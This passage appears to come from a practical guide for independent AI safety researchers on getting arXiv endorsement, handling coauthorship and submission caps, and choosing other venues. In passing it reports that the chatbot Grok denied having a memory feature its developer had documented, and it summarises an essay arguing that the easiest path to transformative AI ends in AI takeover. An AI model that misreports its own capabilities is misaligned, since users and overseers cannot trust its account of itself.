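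If the paper tests a known interpretability method on a new model, the method's inventor is an obvious person to ask for an endorsement, but probably gets the most requests. Someone who published a follow-up two years ago may be a better choice, because they know the problem well enough to judge the paper in a few minutes and may be pleased that somebody read their work.

The email can be short, but it should say what the paper found, which of the recipient's results it uses and that the author is unaffiliated, and include the link from arXiv's request. arXiv lets the author decide whether to include the draft or a link to a scholarly profile, such as an ORCID page (ORCID gives researchers a permanent identifier). An author the recipient doesn't know should attach the draft, because endorsers are supposed to either know the author or see the paper. It also helps to say that the recipient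 is free to ignore the request, since a reluctant endorser might otherwise record a negative vote.

arXiv's rule against mass emails also covers repeated requests to the same person. It gives no number, but writing to one person, waiting ten days and then trying another is clearly within the rule. It is slow, though: five unanswered emails at that pace take seven weeks. Automating the search is a poor way to save time. One independent researcher's request for the cryptography and security category, which appeared on a public forum in May 2026, still had a placeholder in capital letters where the recipient's own work should have been.

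Few endorsers publish their conditions for helping strangers. Martin Monperrus, a software engineering professor at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, does so in *ArXiv Endorsement Protocol*, and reports getting many requests, more of them since generative AI arrived. Monperrus asks for three things:

- a LinkedIn profile with the site's identity verification badge
- a complete draft as a PDF, because an abstract is not enough
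- a pass from an automated AI review, which Monperrus runs

The author also has to name the subject area. These conditions are stricter than arXiv's, which don't require an endorser to check a paper's soundness. They would exclude a forum author who wants to stay pseudonymous, and anyone with an unpublished result might reasonably ask which AI service will process the draft. But they give a competent stranger clear requirements to meet, which is better than guessing why an email went unanswered. They also show that an endorser now worries that the person may not exist or that nobody has checked the paper.

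### Asking in public

Under Brauner's 2022 LessWrong post, Brauner offered to endorse people or help them find endorsers. Holmes made a more tentative offer and warned that it might not help, having never posted in computer science. Under the domain rule it wouldn't have. Brauner's offer is more than four years old, and anyone who takes it up should check that Brauner still qualifies. Both of them also advised using an academic address to avoid endorsement. **That advice has been out of date since 21 January 2026.**

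More recently, authors who need help have made the requests themselves. One LessWrong user wanted a cs.AI endorser for a paper arguing that solving AI safety might lead humanity to hand over control anyway. The author had questioned Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini adversarially and reported that all three gave a 55–80% probability of doom, with Gemini's estimate rising from 30% to 80% over the conversation. The author said that LessWrong had rejected the paper under a policy against work that treats language models as test subjects, and that arXiv was the proper place for research that evaluates them.

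The author is right that arXiv accepts such research. But when a model's estimate moves from 30% to 80% under sustained argument, that mainly shows that argument can change the estimate, so the final number is weak evidence about the risk. Mentioning the LessWrong rejection was honest, but it also gave potential endorsers a reason to be wary.

Another LessWrong user wanted a cs.AI endorser for a paper about the chatbot Grok, which had denied having a memory feature and then found its developer's documentation of that feature online. Similar requests have appeared on the forums of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An undergraduate asked for help with a study of a small character-level language model, and an independent researcher with a paper on how a language model reasons about chess said they were stuck at "arXiv's endorsement wall". A student in Harvard's data science programme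 who also led product work at Amazon needed an endorser too, so people with institutional ties can also have this problem.

It is hard to tell how often these requests work, because endorsers vote privately on arXiv and an author who gets an endorsement has little reason to update the thread. When Schelpe asked for a cs.LG endorsement on the forum of DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, someone replied that it was probably the wrong place to ask, since the forum is mainly for people taking the company's courses.

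Public requests for endorsement mostly reach other people who can't endorse. They often describe the eligibility rule carefully, as *Public ML Community Post* does, but few readers of a beginners' forum will meet it. Several authors also posted their endorsement codes openly, which saves a willing endorser an email but presumably makes it just as easy for an unimpressed one to vote no.

LessWrong has more eligible readers, but posting the research there is a better way to find an endorser than posting a bare request. The author could then write privately to someone who leaves a detailed comment. That person will have read the work and perhaps argued with the author about it, which is close to what arXiv wants an endorser to have done. This won't work if the post attracts no informed comments, but the author loses little by trying.

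Competition for endorsers is probably worst in cs.AI. According to 闻乐 (2026), a writer for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, submissions to that category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while arXiv's other categories roughly doubled. (This is probably the sixfold rise that Gault attributed to computer science as a whole.) Since one endorsement should cover all of computer science, an interpretability author can ask for endorsement in cs.LG, where the paper belongs, without losing access to cs.AI.

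### Writing with an established coauthor

A newcomer doesn't need endorsement for a first paper if an endorsed coauthor uploads it. The submitter then receives a paper password, which coauthors enter on arXiv's site with the paper's identifier to claim ownership. A coauthor without the password can request ownership instead. arXiv explains in *Authority Records* that its staff check these requests, which may take a couple of days.

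Claiming ownership puts the paper on the newcomer's author record and lets them upload revised versions. But it doesn't get them endorsed for their next solo paper if they have only a personal email address. In *Math Endorsement*, arXiv tells such people to switch to an institutional address, which an independent researcher usually can't do.

The working relationship with the coauthor helps more. The coauthor now knows the newcomer, has seen how they work, and, if eligible, can endorse the solo paper in a few minutes. A newcomer should therefore claim the first paper immediately and ask the coauthor about endorsement before starting the second submission.

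An established researcher who helped design the experiments or wrote part of the argument belongs on the paper as a coauthor, while someone who only read a draft or agreed to upload it belongs in the acknowledgements. Offering authorship in return for the upload would misstate who did the work, and arXiv treats falsified authorship as an ethical violation. The submitter also needs every coauthor's consent. arXiv doesn't settle authorship disputes and refers complaints to the submitter's institution. That may help a newcomer whose professor left them off a paper, but an independent submitter has no institution to receive the complaint.

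Coauthorship works best while the research is unfinished. Rice's forum post became a paper because Manheim pushed for it and shared the work. A newcomer with a complete paper has less to offer a coauthor and may have to reopen questions they thought were settled.

Mentoring programmes can arrange this kind of collaboration from the start. MATS places people new to alignment research with established mentors for several months, and SPAR does something similar part-time and remotely. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) came from such a collaboration. Andy Arditi, who was listed as independent, worked with several coauthors in Nanda's group at MATS. They posted the main result on LessWrong in April 2024 and had the paper on arXiv by June, with Nanda as the last author. Nanda already had papers on arXiv, so the team could have uploaded this one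 without a new endorsement.

One success doesn't show how often participants finish with a preprint. The programmes also choose applicants who seem likely to do publishable work, so even a high rate would partly reflect selection. Getting into a competitive programme is much harder than getting an endorsement. Applying makes sense for someone who wants supervision, but less so for someone who only wants to post a finished paper.

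To spare forum authors most of the work of getting onto arXiv, one commenter under Brauner's post wanted to pay someone to contact them, convert their posts to LaTeX and publish the papers centrally. Holmes suspected that arXiv would dislike an account that posted other people's papers. arXiv does expect authors to submit their own work, and its *Submission Guidelines* allow third-party submissions only under limited conditions. A service could still do the conversion, and Brauner suggested that the communications staff at FAR, an AI safety nonprofit, might help. The author would still have to find an endorser and upload the paper.

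### The limit of two papers a month

Holmes advised in 2022 that it doesn't really matter which coauthor submits a paper. The choice matters more now because arXiv caps how many papers each person can submit per month. The cap applies across all categories, so a mentor can't submit two papers to cs.LG and another two to cs.CY in the same month.

If a mentor has five mentees who all finish papers in October and uploads all five, two go up in October, two in November and one in December, leaving one place in those three months for the mentor's own work. A rejected submission also uses up a place. 闻乐 reports that arXiv makes no special arrangement for conference deadlines or backlogs and advises people to plan ahead. A submission that the author deletes before arXiv announces it doesn't count, so someone who spots a mistake in time can start again.

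Since 2024, each submitter has also been limited to three active submissions at once. If "active" means waiting for a decision or announcement, a mentor whose two October papers were still on hold in November could submit only one more until one of the three cleared.

The mentor can avoid most of this by endorsing the mentees, who then upload their own papers. An endorsement doesn't count toward the submission limit, so all five papers could go up in October, and each mentee would have an endorsement for later work in computer science. A mentor who isn't yet eligible to endorse can share the uploading with other coauthors. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit this way.

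The blogger was unsure whether revised versions count toward the submission limit. arXiv's current moderation policy limits them separately, to one a week after the fifth version, so a newcomer can correct a paper without using up a new submission. For most independent researchers with a single paper, the submission limit will matter only if moderators reject the paper or if the coauthor who was going to upload it has no submissions left.

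### Publishing somewhere else

Someone who can't find an endorser can still put a paper on the public record. Zenodo, a general repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, accepts uploads from anyone and gives each one a DOI, a permanent identifier that people can cite. OSF, where Byrnes posted the series that arXiv had rejected, also gives preprints a DOI. PhilArchive, the paper archive of the large philosophy index PhilPapers, suits conceptual arguments about AI risk. A commenter under Brauner's post recommended PhilPapers for its milder moderation.

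| Venue | Who has to approve the paper | Identifier | Google Scholar | Standing in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenodo | Nobody, beyond basic checks for abuse | DOI | Unreliable | Low |
| OSF | Light screening | DOI | Usually | Low |
| PhilArchive | Editors, mainly for relevance to philosophy | PhilPapers record | Usually | Low, but better among philosophers |
| Conference workshop | Referees, fairly lightly | Usually a page on the review site | Often | Moderate, and good for meeting people |
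| Journal | Referees and an editor | Usually a DOI | Yes | Depends on the journal |

The ratings for standing are rough judgements, but authors seem to agree that Zenodo doesn't replace arXiv. The chess researcher had already posted the paper on Zenodo and was still looking for an arXiv endorser. A Zenodo record dates the work and gives potential endorsers something to read, so it is sensible to have one while waiting. It might even be enough for a reader like the research consultant, who searched publication repositories as well as Google Scholar.

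Workshops are especially useful to researchers who lack contacts. These small meetings, attached to conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR, often accept short or preliminary papers. The referees are likely to include people who could endorse the author, and acceptance gives people who don't know the author some reason to trust the work. The author has to meet a deadline, wait several weeks and often pay a registration fee. Many workshops use the reviewing site OpenReview, where new users without an institutional email may wait up to two weeks for approval. Workshop acceptance probably won't get a literature review or position paper onto arXiv, because arXiv said when it introduced its rule on such papers that workshop reviewing is generally not rigorous enough.

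A journal can satisfy the rule, but it is generally a poor plan to choose a second-tier one just because it is easier to get into, since a weak journal does little for a paper's reputation. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is a better first choice for many alignment papers. It is free, takes submissions all year and considers surveys. Its referees ask whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested, so a careful paper with a modest result has a fair chance. The author has to allow months for review and revision.

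Some forum writing doesn't need a research venue. Brauner's example was an essay by Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, arguing that the easiest path to transformative AI probably ends in AI takeover unless people take specific countermeasures. Brauner thought it deserved readers across the AI community but wouldn't quite fit arXiv, and suggested outlets ranging from low effort (the website Towards Data Science) to high effort (*MIT Technology Review*).
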